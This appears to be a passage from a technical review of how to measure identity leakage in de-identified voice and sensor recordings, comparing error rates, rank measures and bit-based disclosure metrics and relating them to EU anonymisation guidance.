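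| | Even attacker | Patchy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 30% | 30% |
| True-match rate at a 0.1% false-match rate | 2% | 57% |
| Rank-1 accuracy among 40 candidates | 16% | 58% |
| Rank-1 accuracy among 1,000 candidates | 2% | 57% |

Against the patchy attacker, a de-identifier would have failed for more than half of the people in the release, yet an evaluator could not tell it by its EER from one that gives everyone moderate protection. This seems to me the most serious objection to the EER, and an evaluator can address it by also reporting the true-match rate at a low false-match rate.

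Brümmer and colleagues supply a more mathematical objection. Let π be the share of all pairs that really come from the same person. An attacker's overall error rate is then

π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-match rate.

Suppose that the attacker is calibrated, meaning that it knows how many times likelier each score is for a mated pair than for a non-mated one. It makes the fewest errors by accepting a pair when that ratio is at least (1 − π)/π. As π grows, the threshold falls, and Brümmer and colleagues show that the overall error rate changes at a speed equal to the miss rate minus the false-match rate. The error rate therefore rises while misses are the commoner mistake, falls once false matches are, and peaks where the two are equal. That peak is the EER, so

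overall error rate ≤ min(π, 1 − π, EER).

For a calibrated attacker, the EER is the error rate under the mix of pairs least favourable to the attacker. *The Privacy ZEBRA* (Nautsch, Patino and colleagues, 2020) describes the EER as the attacker's worst possible decision policy and concludes that it overstates protection.

The conclusion is only partly justified. If one pair in 1,000 is a match, the bound is 0.1%, but an attacker can reach 0.1% by answering "different people" every time, without learning anything. A low error rate at an extreme π mostly reflects an easy question. Real attackers can also do worse than the EER. In one of Brümmer and colleagues' tests, on very clean speech, a recogniser had an EER of about 0.1% but made far more errors because its calibration did not suit the recordings. The argument does show that a single error rate cannot describe an attacker whose mix of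 pairs is unknown. Nautsch and colleagues instead average over all possible mixes and express the leakage in bits.

### What speaks for it

The EER is a single number that requires no choice of costs or threshold and does not depend on the length of the candidate list. The VoicePrivacy organisers have used it in every edition, so it is also the only measure for comparing voice de-identifiers across six years, provided the attackers are equally strong.

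The equal error rate also tends to agree with other measures. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* found that it behaved much like a calibration-based cost that accounts for all thresholds. Chandra and colleagues measured rank-1 accuracy among 40 speakers for the seven systems from the Attacker Challenge. They used the official type of attacker, retrained on each system's output.

| De-identifier | EER | Rank-1 accuracy |
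|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 12.4% |
| T12-5 | 33.2% | 5.4% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% |
| T25-1 | 39.8% | 4.9% |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% |

Excluding T10-2, the systems rank in the same order on both measures, except that B5 and T12-5 swap places. The real attackers also look more like the even attacker than the patchy one. Against B4, where the EER was about 30%, rank-1 accuracy was 12%. At that EER, the even attacker would reach 16% and the patchy one 58%.

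T10-2 is the striking exception. Chandra and colleagues present it as a leak that the EER missed, but the two tests used different pairs of recordings. The EER test compares a fixed set of references with a separate set of test recordings. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the T10-2 references still carried the original voices, which would make them a poor match for the test recordings. For the rank test, they pooled the two sets and divided them again, so many comparisons were between recordings that T10-2 had treated alike. The rank test helped expose the fault in the data mainly because it paired the recordings differently. An EER on the pooled recordings would probably have been low and revealed the leak too.

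Šterns and colleagues propose that evaluators publish the mated and non-mated scores, so that others can compute any measure later. This is a good idea, but two pooled lists of scores are not enough to compute the rank measures. In the invented table, swapping the scores 0.71, 0.66 and 0.64 with the scores 0.56, 0.50 and 0.44 in Eva's row leaves both lists and the 20% EER unchanged. But the right person now comes first for everyone except Eva, so rank-1 accuracy rises from 40% to 80%. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table, labelling each score with its test recording and reference.

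### One recording against a thousand candidates

Suppose an attacker with an EER of 30% has one test recording and a list of 1,000 people, one of whom made it. At the EER threshold, the right person passes 70% of the time, and about 300 of the 999 others (30%) also pass. Each person who passes therefore has only about a 0.2% chance of being the right one.

An EER of 30% does not by itself show ample protection in a large population, because an attacker need not treat all 300 candidates alike. The even attacker, naming only the top-ranked candidate, is right 2% of the time, about 20 times as often as a guesser. The patchy attacker is right 57% of the time. The EER does not show which of them a real attacker resembles, so that has to be measured separately.

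An evaluator should choose a lower false-match rate when the attacker's list is longer. At a rate of 0.1%, a search produces an average of one wrong match with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 wrong matches with a million.

### Longer lists of candidates

Rank-1 accuracy falls as the list grows, because every added person is another chance for someone to score higher than the right one. For lists shorter than the one in the test, the evaluator can calculate the accuracy from the ranks. If the right person has rank r among N candidates, the chance that they come first in a random list of n that includes them is

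C(N − r, n − 1) / C(N − 1, n − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaged over the five rows of the invented table, this gives 70% for two candidates, 53% for three, 45% for four and 40% for all five.

Predicting accuracy for longer lists of people requires a model. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) begins with the simplest case, in which each person has a fixed set of known facts, such as age, sex and postcode. An attacker who finds three people with the same facts has a one-in-three chance of naming the right one. Averaged over everybody, the accuracy is the number of different combinations of facts divided by the number of people.

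The problem is then to predict how many different fingerprints n people will have. Rocher and colleagues use a Pitman–Yor process, a standard statistical model with two parameters, d and α. If n people have shown K different fingerprints so far, the next person brings a new one with probability (α + dK)/(α + n). When d is close to 1, new fingerprints keep appearing almost as fast as new people, and accuracy falls slowly. When d is near zero, new fingerprints become rare and accuracy drops quickly. The expected accuracy among n people is

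κ(n) = (1/(n·d)) × [Γ(1+α)·Γ(n+d+α) / (Γ(d+α)·Γ(n+α)) − α],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For one person the formula gives 1, as it should. Rocher and colleagues convert d and α into two quantities that are easier to interpret: the entropy of the fingerprints, and a "tail complexity" that is near 1 when there are many rare fingerprints and −1 when all fingerprints are equally common.

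To forecast accuracy at a given list length, the evaluator measures accuracy for at least two lengths, fits the formula's parameters to the results with more weight on the longer lists, and evaluates the formula at the given length. In the paper's example, accuracies of 99% among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 lead to a forecast of 21% among 10,000. A population with 2,150 equally common fingerprints would give roughly the same two measurements, and accuracy among 10,000 people who share 2,150 fingerprints can be at most 21.5%.

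Two attackers with similar accuracy in a small test can perform very differently on a larger population. Among 100 people, a face recogniser from Google, a method that identifies authors by their writing and one that identifies phone users by their contacts all do about equally well. According to the fitted curves, the writing and contact methods quickly fail as the number of people grows beyond 100 to 1,000, while the face recogniser would still identify 62% of people among the whole world's population.

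Rocher and colleagues tested the formula on 476 measured curves. For a tenfold extrapolation, the error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching on fixed facts and 10.2 points for machine-learning recognition from noisy data, which is the relevant case for sensor recordings. The theory does not strictly cover this second case, since a person's recordings vary, so they rely on the formula's fit to the curves. None of the curves comes from voices, gait, heart signals or de-identified recordings of any kind.

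The supplement by Rocher and colleagues lists the errors for each dataset. The last column gives the error from guessing a random number between zero and the last measured accuracy.

| Data | Longest list measured | List forecast | Typical error (points) | Error of a random number (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location traces | 50,000 | 500,000 | 2.7 | 30.2 |
| Faces | 100,000 | 1,000,001 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
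| Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,001 | 20.9 | 28.7 |
| Writing style | 50 | 500 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Phone contacts | 43 | 43,000 | 32.0 | 28.8 |

The forecasts are good when the measured list is already long. Most sensor studies stop at lists of about 50 people. From lists of that length, the forecasts are barely better than the random number for a tenfold extrapolation and worse than it for a thousandfold one.

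Other curves do worse overall. *Expanding the attack surface*, a study of location and grocery-shopping records, found that the accuracy of its attack falls slowly as the number of people grows, and fitted the decline almost perfectly with a cubic curve in the logarithm of that number. But a close fit within the measured range is weak evidence that the curve holds beyond it. Rocher and colleagues tried a similar curve, a quadratic, and its tenfold forecasts for machine-learning recognition were off by 26.2 points, against 10.2 for their own formula.

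Mistakes of this kind can make a release look much safer than it is. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tests a method that others had used to argue that large datasets protect privacy. In phone location records, two known places and times singled out 86% of people in a group of 200,000. From this, the method predicted 30% among a million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, and Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that this always gives the lowest possible estimate of the risk.

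The clinic example requires an estimate of how well MIRAGE would protect 1,000 patients instead of 40. Carr and colleagues tested only the full list of 40. Their strongest attacker, a network called MixFormer that they trained on MIRAGE's output and tuned for identification, was right 49.3% of the time. If there were about 24 equally common fingerprints, accuracy would be 49.3% among 40 people and 2.4% among 1,000. An attacker who recognises 48% of people for certain and guesses about the rest would also be right 49.3% of the time among 40 people, but 48% of the time among 1,000. The formula can reproduce both curves, so this one measurement cannot determine its two parameters.

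The evaluator could add more points to the curve by calculating the accuracy for random lists of 5, 10 and 20 of the 40 people. This would rule out many curves, but the forecast would still assume that new patients resemble the 40 volunteers, which is doubtful because the volunteers' recordings helped to train MIRAGE. The results for writing style also suggest an error of around 11 points even at 400 or 500 people. An evaluator can reasonably publish MIRAGE's measured curve from 2 to 40 candidates, but would need recordings of more people to extend it.

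## Measuring leakage in bits

An EER describes the attacker at one threshold, and rank-1 accuracy describes only its first choice. Several other measures use all of the attacker's scores, and most give the result in bits of information. Šterns and colleagues explain how these measures relate by dividing an evaluation into two phases. In the first, score generation, the attacker compares recordings and produces one set of mated scores and one of non-mated scores. The two sets largely overlap if the de-identifier has worked. In the second, score interpretation, the evaluator summarises how well the sets separate, using the EER or one of the measures below.

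Šterns and colleagues write that all existing linkage measures use only these two sets. But similarity rank disclosure, which they also list, needs the whole table of scores, as other rank measures do.

The invented five-person example, which had an EER of 20%, is small enough to work through by hand. Its 5 mated and 20 non-mated scores fall into four bands.

| Score | Mated | Non-mated | Likelihood ratio |
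|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.71 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 20 | Infinite |
| 0.58 to 0.71 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 3 |
| 0.47 to 0.56 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 1 |
| Below 0.47 | 0 of 5 | 12 of 20 | 0 |

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more likely a score is for a mated pair than for a non-mated one. In the second band it is (3/5) / (4/20) = 3. An attacker learns nothing from a score with a ratio of 1.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

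The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, charges the attacker for misleading or vague evidence:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs].

An attacker who always reports a ratio of 1 receives a penalty of exactly one bit per pair, so Cllr is 1. A confident, correct ratio receives almost no penalty, while a ratio of 1,000 for two different people receives about ten bits. Implementers should check for the factor of ½, which is missing from the formula in *A Comparative Study of Speech Anonymization Metrics* (Maouche, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020), although the paper's results are on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

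Raw Cllr is a poor measure of privacy because it also penalises an attacker whose scores are on the wrong scale. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021) report a Cllr of 26.8 for unaltered women's voices in *Supplementary material to the paper The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, although the EER was only 7.66%. The attacker separated the speakers well, but its scores greatly overstated the evidence. One baseline's Cllr reached 151.8 with de-identified test speech and original references, which a reader could easily mistake for strong protection.

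Evaluators therefore report Cllr-min, the loss that remains after the best possible calibration. The four bands above come from pool adjacent violators, an algorithm that sorts the scores and merges neighbouring ones until the share of mated pairs never falls as the score rises. In the example, the average loss is 0.45 bits for mated pairs and 0.60 for non-mated pairs, so Cllr-min is 0.52. Subtracting this from one gives 0.48 bits, the information that a score gives about whether two recordings come from the same person, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The calibration uses the true answers, so Cllr-min describes an attacker who knows exactly how much to trust each score.

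Cllr-min can differ between cases that have the same EER. Maouche and colleagues constructed three cases with eight pairs each. The EER was 25% in all three, but Cllr-min was 0.50, 0.59 and 0.65.

### Linkability

Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, wanted to measure whether someone could link the protected fingerprint or face records that one person has in two databases. Their measure starts from a single score s:

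D(s) = max(0, P(same person | s) − P(different people | s)).

If a score makes "same person" 75% likely, D is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If "different people" is at least as likely, D is 0, because the attacker cannot link the records from that score. The global measure is the average of D over the mated scores. It is 0 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. Because D is a difference between probabilities, the global measure is not in bits.

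The two probabilities depend on how common mated pairs are before the attacker sees any score. Writing ω for the ratio of mated to non-mated pairs, Bayes' theorem gives

P(same person | s) = ω·LR(s) / (1 + ω·LR(s)).

With ω = 1, the four bands in the example have D values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the global measure is (1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.5. An attacker with five candidates faces four non-mated pairs for every mated one, so ω is 1/4. The second band's D then drops to 0 and the global measure falls to 0.2, so a linkability value is hard to interpret without its ω. When the real ratio is unknown, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend ω = 1, which corresponds to a database of two people and is the worst case for privacy.

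Setting D to zero for low scores is the most debatable step. Nautsch and colleagues object that evidence excluding a person is still evidence. Suppose half the non-mated pairs receive scores that no mated pair receives, and the other scores reveal nothing more. Every mated pair then has a likelihood ratio of 2. An attacker with 1,000 candidates can rule out about 500 after one recording, and after ten recordings with independent evidence only about one wrong candidate remains. Yet linkability is zero for each recording with the realistic ω of 1/999. It is 0.33 with ω = 1, which is another reason to prefer that setting.

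Linkability has an advantage over Cllr-min when a higher score does not always mean a better match. Maouche and colleagues simulated a de-identifier that gives each of speaker A's recordings one of two artificial voices at random, and gives speaker B a voice halfway between them. Two recordings of A score either very high or very low, while a recording of A and one of B always score in the middle. An attacker who treats both extremes as matches is almost always right, and linkability is 0.99. Cllr-min is 0.81, which looks fairly private, because its calibration assumes that higher scores favour a match. In a similar example in *Anonymizing Speech*, the EER is 50% on the raw scores and 15% after a calibration without that assumption.

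This seems to be rare in practice. Maouche and colleagues also tested 72 combinations of de-identifier, voice-selection rule, attacker and scoring method on real speech. In all of them, Cllr-min was close to one minus linkability, as in the example with five people (0.52 and 0.5). They still recommend linkability, because later de-identifiers might be designed to produce the awkward score patterns.

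However, linkability is computed from a histogram of the scores, and narrow bins make small tests look leaky. With bins 0.01 wide, each of the five mated scores in the example would be alone in its bin, and linkability would be 1. An evaluator can check for this by shuffling the "mated" and "non-mated" labels and recomputing linkability, since any that remains comes from the binning.

Averaging D over one person's mated scores gives that person's linkability. Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2021), in *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment*, converted all speakers' speech to a single target voice, retrained the attacker on the result, and repeated this for 40 target voices. Average linkability fell from 0.90 to about 0.73 for women and from 0.96 to about 0.76 for men. The drop came from about half of the speakers. For the rest, linkability was as high as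 on the original speech, so the de-identifier had removed nothing that this attacker used. The choice of target voice made hardly any difference.

### ZEBRA's average and worst case

Cllr-min assumes that "same person" and "different people" are equally likely beforehand, but nobody knows what a real attacker believes. Nautsch and colleagues deal with this in their ZEBRA framework (short for "zero evidence biometric recognition assessment") by averaging over every possible prior. Let π be the attacker's prior probability that two recordings match, and H(π) the uncertainty in bits that goes with it. The expected disclosure is

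D_ECE = ∫₀¹ [H(π) − H(π | scores)] dπ,

the average reduction in uncertainty that the scores bring. It is 0 for perfect privacy and 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits when the scores separate completely. Nautsch and colleagues solve the integral, so the evaluator only has to average a simple function over the calibrated likelihood ratios:

Z(x) = [(x − 3)(x − 1) + 2 ln x] / [4(x − 1)²],

D_ECE = [mean of Z(LR) over mated pairs + mean of Z(1/LR) over non-mated pairs] / ln 2.

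For the example with five people this gives 0.34 bits.

The expected disclosure seems to add little to Cllr-min. Nautsch and colleagues tested women's speech from the 2020 VoicePrivacy data. They compared the original recordings with two baselines, B1, which replaces the vector describing the speaker's voice, and B2, which shifts the voice's resonances. The supplement to the 2020 results lists Cllr-min for what appears to be the same test. Multiplying 1 − Cllr-min by 0.72 almost reproduces the expected disclosure:

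| Speech | Cllr-min | 0.72 × (1 − Cllr-min) | Expected disclosure | Worst case (log₁₀ LR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.183 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 3.98 |
| B2 | 0.491 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 3.58 |
| B1 | 0.839 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.27 |

ZEBRA's second number, the worst-case disclosure, is the strongest evidence that any pair in the test produced, for or against a match. Nautsch and colleagues convert it to a letter, from 0 for no evidence to F for a likelihood ratio of a million or more. All three rows above fall into category C, in which an attacker with no prior preference would be wrong between once in 100 and once in 10,000 decisions. B1 discloses much less than B2 on average, but under both, at least one person's recordings gave strong evidence.

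The worst case depends heavily on the size of the test. ZEBRA adds dummy scores at the ends of the sorted list to avoid infinite ratios. As a result, if k mated scores lie above every non-mated one, the highest ratio is roughly k times the number of non-mated pairs divided by the number of mated pairs. This test had 548 mated and 11,196 non-mated pairs, so a perfect attacker would reach a ratio of about 11,200, or 4.05 on the logarithmic scale. No de-identifier could therefore be rated E or F, however badly it failed. The 2.27 for B1 depends on about nine mated pairs. Evaluators should publish the number of pairs with the letter and not compare letters from tests of different sizes.

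### Similarity rank disclosure

The measures so far concern a yes-or-no question about a pair. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, measure instead how far a recording narrows down a list of N people. The steps are:

1. Compare a test recording with one reference for each of the N people and sort the references from most to least similar.
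2. Note the rank of the right person.
3. Repeat for all test recordings, count how often each rank k occurs, and divide by the number of recordings to get its probability p_k.
4. If there are too few recordings for a reliable histogram, fit a smooth curve (a beta-binomial distribution) to it.
5. Convert each rank to bits: disclosure at rank k = log₂(N × p_k).
6. Report the mean disclosure, which is the sum of p_k × log₂(N × p_k) over all ranks, and the maximum disclosure, which is the highest value at any rank.

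Guessing puts the right person at each rank with probability 1/N, so N × p_k is 1 and the disclosure is zero. Each additional bit doubles how often the right person appears at that rank. The disclosure is negative at ranks where the right person appears less often than by chance.

The published formulas contain sign errors. Bäckström and colleagues print log₂ N − log₂ p, which would give 2 log₂ N for pure guessing and would rise as the rank became less likely. This contradicts their explanation that a positive disclosure means a raised probability. Chandra and colleagues print −log₂ p − log₂ N, which reverses the sign of the correct quantity. The errors affect only the printed formulas. Chandra and colleagues ranked the right person first in 56.63% of tests on original speech with 40 people, and log₂(40 × 0.5663) = 4.50, the value in their results. The results of Bäckström and colleagues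 also fit log₂(N × p).

### From 43.4% to bits

In the clinic example, the retrained attacker named the right person out of 40 in 43.4% of recordings. Picking one person out of 40 takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. The disclosure at rank 1 is

log₂(40 × 0.434) = log₂ 17.4 ≈ 4.1 bits.

It would be wrong to conclude that a recording reveals 4.1 of the 5.3 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the least information that the recordings must carry about identity for an attacker to have error rate e:

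information ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the attacker's answer is right. The last term is the uncertainty that remains when the answer is wrong and any of the other 39 people could be the right one. With e = 0.566 and equally many recordings of each person, this gives 5.32 − 0.99 − 2.99 ≈ 1.34 bits.

The two numbers differ because 4.1 bits applies only to the 43.4% of recordings for which the attacker is right. For the others, the right person is somewhere among 39 lower ranks. If those ranks are equally likely, each has a disclosure of log₂(40 × 0.566/39) ≈ −0.78 bits, since the attacker's ranking has pointed away from the right person. The average is

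0.434 × 4.12 − 0.566 × 0.78 ≈ 1.34 bits,

the same as Fano's minimum.

| Attacker in the clinic example | Rank-1 accuracy | Rank-1 disclosure | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| On original data | 75.4% | 4.9 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Retrained | 43.4% | 4.1 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Frozen | 10.4% | 2.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Guessing | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |

The actual disclosure could be well above the minimum. If the right person ranked second or third equally often whenever they weren't first, the mean disclosure would be 3.8 bits at the same rank-1 accuracy. Publishing the full histogram of ranks would let readers calculate the actual mean.

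Even the histogram leaves out the attacker's confidence. Suppose an attacker recognises 42% of recordings with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its rank-1 accuracy is 43.4% and its wrong ranks are equally likely, so its mean disclosure is 1.34 bits. But because the attacker can tell its certain answers from its guesses, it gains all 5.3 bits from the recordings it recognises and nothing from the others, an average of 2.2 bits. It is therefore safer to treat the mean disclosure as a minimum too.

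### What the measure found in speech

Bäckström and colleagues applied the measure to unaltered speech. In telephone conversations by 11,696 people, the distribution of a speaker's pitch disclosed 0.99 bits on average, the distribution of speech sounds 2.45 bits, and word choice and style 0.66 bits. Pitch ranked the right person first 0.38% of the time, about 44 times as often as guessing would. On a different set of 1,251 people, a speaker-recognition network disclosed 9.97 of a possible 10.3 bits.

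They also fitted a curve to each speaker's own ranks. For each of the four features, a few people had a mean disclosure near the maximum, so the feature could identify them almost perfectly even when the average across speakers was about one bit. The individual histograms were sparse, so the exact values for these people are uncertain. Longer recordings disclosed more at first, but for pitch, disclosure levelled off and then fell slightly, probably because people's voices vary over time.

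Chandra and colleagues computed the disclosure for the seven de-identifiers from the Attacker Challenge, using the same 40-speaker test that gave the rank-1 accuracies. They used a frozen recognition network as well as the retrained ones.

| Speech | EER | Mean disclosure, frozen | Mean disclosure, retrained | Maximum disclosure, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 2.19 | – | – |
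| B3 | 27.3% | 0.06 | 0.52 | 2.35 |
| B4 | 30.3% | 0.02 | 0.26 | 2.30 |
| T12-5 | 33.2% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| B5 | 34.3% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| T25-1 | 39.8% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 0.52 | 3.12 | 4.79 |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

T10-2 and T8-5 are equally private by EER, but the mean disclosure is 3.12 bits for T10-2 and 0.03 for T8-5. This gap comes mainly from how the two tests paired the recordings, though the bits do show how large the leak is. B3 and B4 are a better example of the measure's usefulness, although the difference between them is smaller. They have almost the same rank-1 accuracy, but B3 discloses twice as much on average because the right person is more often near the top of the list when not first.

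T10-2 also discloses more than the original speech, 3.12 bits against 2.19, which casts doubt on the figure for original speech. The attacker on original speech identified the right person out of 40 only 56.6% of the time, while a network of the same design, used by Bäckström and colleagues, identified the right person out of 1,251 96.7% of the time. The recordings differ, so the comparison is rough, but the attacker on original speech was probably weaker than it could have been.

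The smallest values in the table are hard to tell from noise. The percentages that Chandra and colleagues report are all multiples of an eighth of a percent, so the test probably had 800 comparisons. A guesser would then put the right person at each of the 40 ranks about 20 times, and random variation around 20 would produce a mean disclosure of about 0.035 bits and a maximum of about 0.5 bits. The frozen attacker's results for B4, T12-5 and B5, with means of 0.02 and maxima of 0.53, therefore look like guessing. So does the retrained attacker's mean of 0.03 for T8-5. But that attacker put the right person first 37 times, where a guesser would average 20, which is unlikely to be luck. The mean can hide a small leak concentrated at rank 1, so an evaluator should report both the mean and the maximum, along with the values a guesser would get in a test of the same size.

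Smoothing the histogram introduces another error. The beta-binomial curve raises the mean disclosure of B4 from 0.26 to 0.41 bits, and that of original speech from 2.19 to 2.75. Bäckström and colleagues estimate that the mean could be off by around half a bit, which is more than the difference between most of these de-identifiers.

### What bits add to an error rate

A measure in bits uses the whole range of scores or ranks and needs no threshold. Bits from independent sources can be added, so an evaluator can estimate what an attacker gains by combining them. If pitch and word choice were independent, they would together disclose about 1.65 bits in the telephone data. Pitch and speech sounds probably aren't independent, since both differ between men and women. Adding their bits would count the speaker's sex twice.

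Results in bits from different measures are not directly comparable, however. ZEBRA's expected disclosure has a maximum of 0.72 bits, while mean rank disclosure has a maximum of log₂ N for N candidates, so half a bit is a severe leak by the first measure but a small one by the second among 40 people. Rank-1 disclosure also depends on the number of candidates, although Bäckström and colleagues argue that disclosure, unlike recognition accuracy, should not. For the invented "patchy" attacker from the previous section, which recognises 57% of people with certainty, it rises from 4.5 bits among 40 candidates to 9.2 among 1,000. For the "even" attacker, it rises from 2.7 to 4.3 bits. A result in bits should therefore always include the measure's name and the number of candidates.

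Chandra and colleagues describe rank disclosure as independent of a classifier's decisions because it works directly on features such as pitch or a network's output. The measure still depends on which features the evaluator chose and how the network learned them. For B3, retraining the network raised the mean disclosure from 0.06 to 0.52 bits, although the de-identified speech had not changed. Šterns and colleagues therefore call any such score a snapshot of one de-identifier, one attacker and one dataset.

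The 0.03 bits for T8-5 come from the official type of 2024 attacker, which later attackers have clearly beaten on that system. Chandra and colleagues also tried a WavLM attacker from Bakari and colleagues that relies on cues other than timbre. After retraining, it ranked the right person first more often than the official type did for every system except T10-2. They report its results only as histograms, so the table above understates the leakage from the other six systems by an unknown number of bits.

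## Singling out and information held beside the signal

Error rates and bits measure how well an attacker can match recordings. A data holder in the European Union also needs to know whether the people in the data are identifiable, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. A clinic that shares recordings of identifiable patients needs a legal basis and has to tell the patients who the recipients will be. Whether people are identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them.

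### Three risks

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, named three risks in an opinion on anonymisation. Singling out means isolating one person's record in a dataset. Linkability means being able to connect records that belong to the same person. Inference means deducing something more about a person from the data.

Most of the attacks described so far test linkability by matching a released recording with a reference. Singling out requires neither a reference nor a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A street may have many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. Someone who can isolate that person can treat them differently from everyone else, and the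 EDPB defines identification as the ability to do this.

### EU law in late 2026

On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had passed pseudonymised data to another organisation. It argued that it did not have to tell the people concerned, because the data was anonymous for the recipient. The Court rejected this argument because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the data was personal for the Board.

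The Court also said that a means of identifying someone does not count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality, because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is against the law.

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines that build on this ruling, and it took comments on them until 30 October. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace the 2014 opinion. The draft turns the three risks into three criteria, and data that meets all of them is safely anonymous.

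| Draft criterion | When data meets it | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to a single person | How often an attacker isolates one person, against chance |
| No Linkage | Likely if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same person | Rank-1 accuracy, true-match rate at a low false-match rate |
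| No Inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular person that depends on that person's data and could affect them | Accuracy of attribute inference, against chance |

The definition of personal data has not changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

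### What the draft guidelines mean for sensor recordings

Taken literally, No Record Isolation is a criterion that nearly every collection of sensor recordings fails, because two people almost never produce identical waveforms, even after de-identification. Failing a criterion is not conclusive, so the data holder must then examine whether the isolated records, alone or linked with other data, allow someone to distinguish the people in them. For sensor data, the answer therefore depends mostly on linkage, and voices, gaits and heartbeats make linkage easier because they stay similar from one recording to the next.

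Anonymity depends on who holds the data, so the evaluator has to choose the attacker with a particular recipient in mind. Suppose the clinic gives its MIRAGE skeletons to a university that has no named recordings of the patients. The skeletons could be anonymous for the university but still personal data for the clinic, which keeps the originals. But if the university is reasonably likely to pass the skeletons on to a company that may be able to recognise the patients, the EDPB considers them personal data for the university too.

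The EDPB also does not accept a recipient's lack of skill as a safeguard, because the recipient could hire someone to run the attack. It does not count contract terms that forbid re-identification as a legal prohibition, and it warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and advises data holders to reassess their data periodically. The speech results support this advice, since the measured error on one unchanged system fell from 40% to 7% in two years.

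A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so an evaluator should not report only the average risk. In the clinic example, the frozen attacker recognised the most exposed person almost five times as often as the average.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on whether the attacker knows which inferences are correct. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker infers the salaries of all employees and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. An attacker who recognises a few people and knows which ones has succeeded, even if the attack fails on everybody else. The true-match rate at a low false-match rate reflects this distinction more closely than rank-1 accuracy or the equal error rate (EER) does.

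### Predicate singling out

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, defined singling out mathematically. The attacker sees the released data and writes a description, or predicate, that each person in the original dataset either fits or does not. The description isolates someone if exactly one person fits it.

Isolation alone proves little, because an attacker who has seen nothing can often isolate someone by luck. Let n be the number of people in the dataset and w the share of the population that fits the description. The probability of exactly one match is

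nw(1 − w)^(n−1).

If each of n people independently fits a description with probability w, the probability that exactly one fits is nw(1 − w)^(n−1), because any of the n people could be the match and the other n − 1 must all fail to fit. In Cohen and Nissim's example, the dataset contains 365 random Americans and the description is "born on March 15th", which gives a probability of about 37%.

An attacker who is guessing does best with a description that fits one person in n, so that one match is expected. A broader description tends to fit several people, and a narrower one tends to fit nobody. With w = 1/n, the formula becomes (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

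| People in the group | Share of the population that fits | Nobody fits | Exactly one fits | Two or more fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 365 | 1/365 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

In a group of two, a description that fits half the population singles someone out when exactly one of them fits it, which happens half the time. In a group of five, a description that fits one fifth of the population singles someone out with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. In a group of ten, with a description that fits one tenth, the probability is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. As the group grows and the share shrinks in proportion, the probability approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%.

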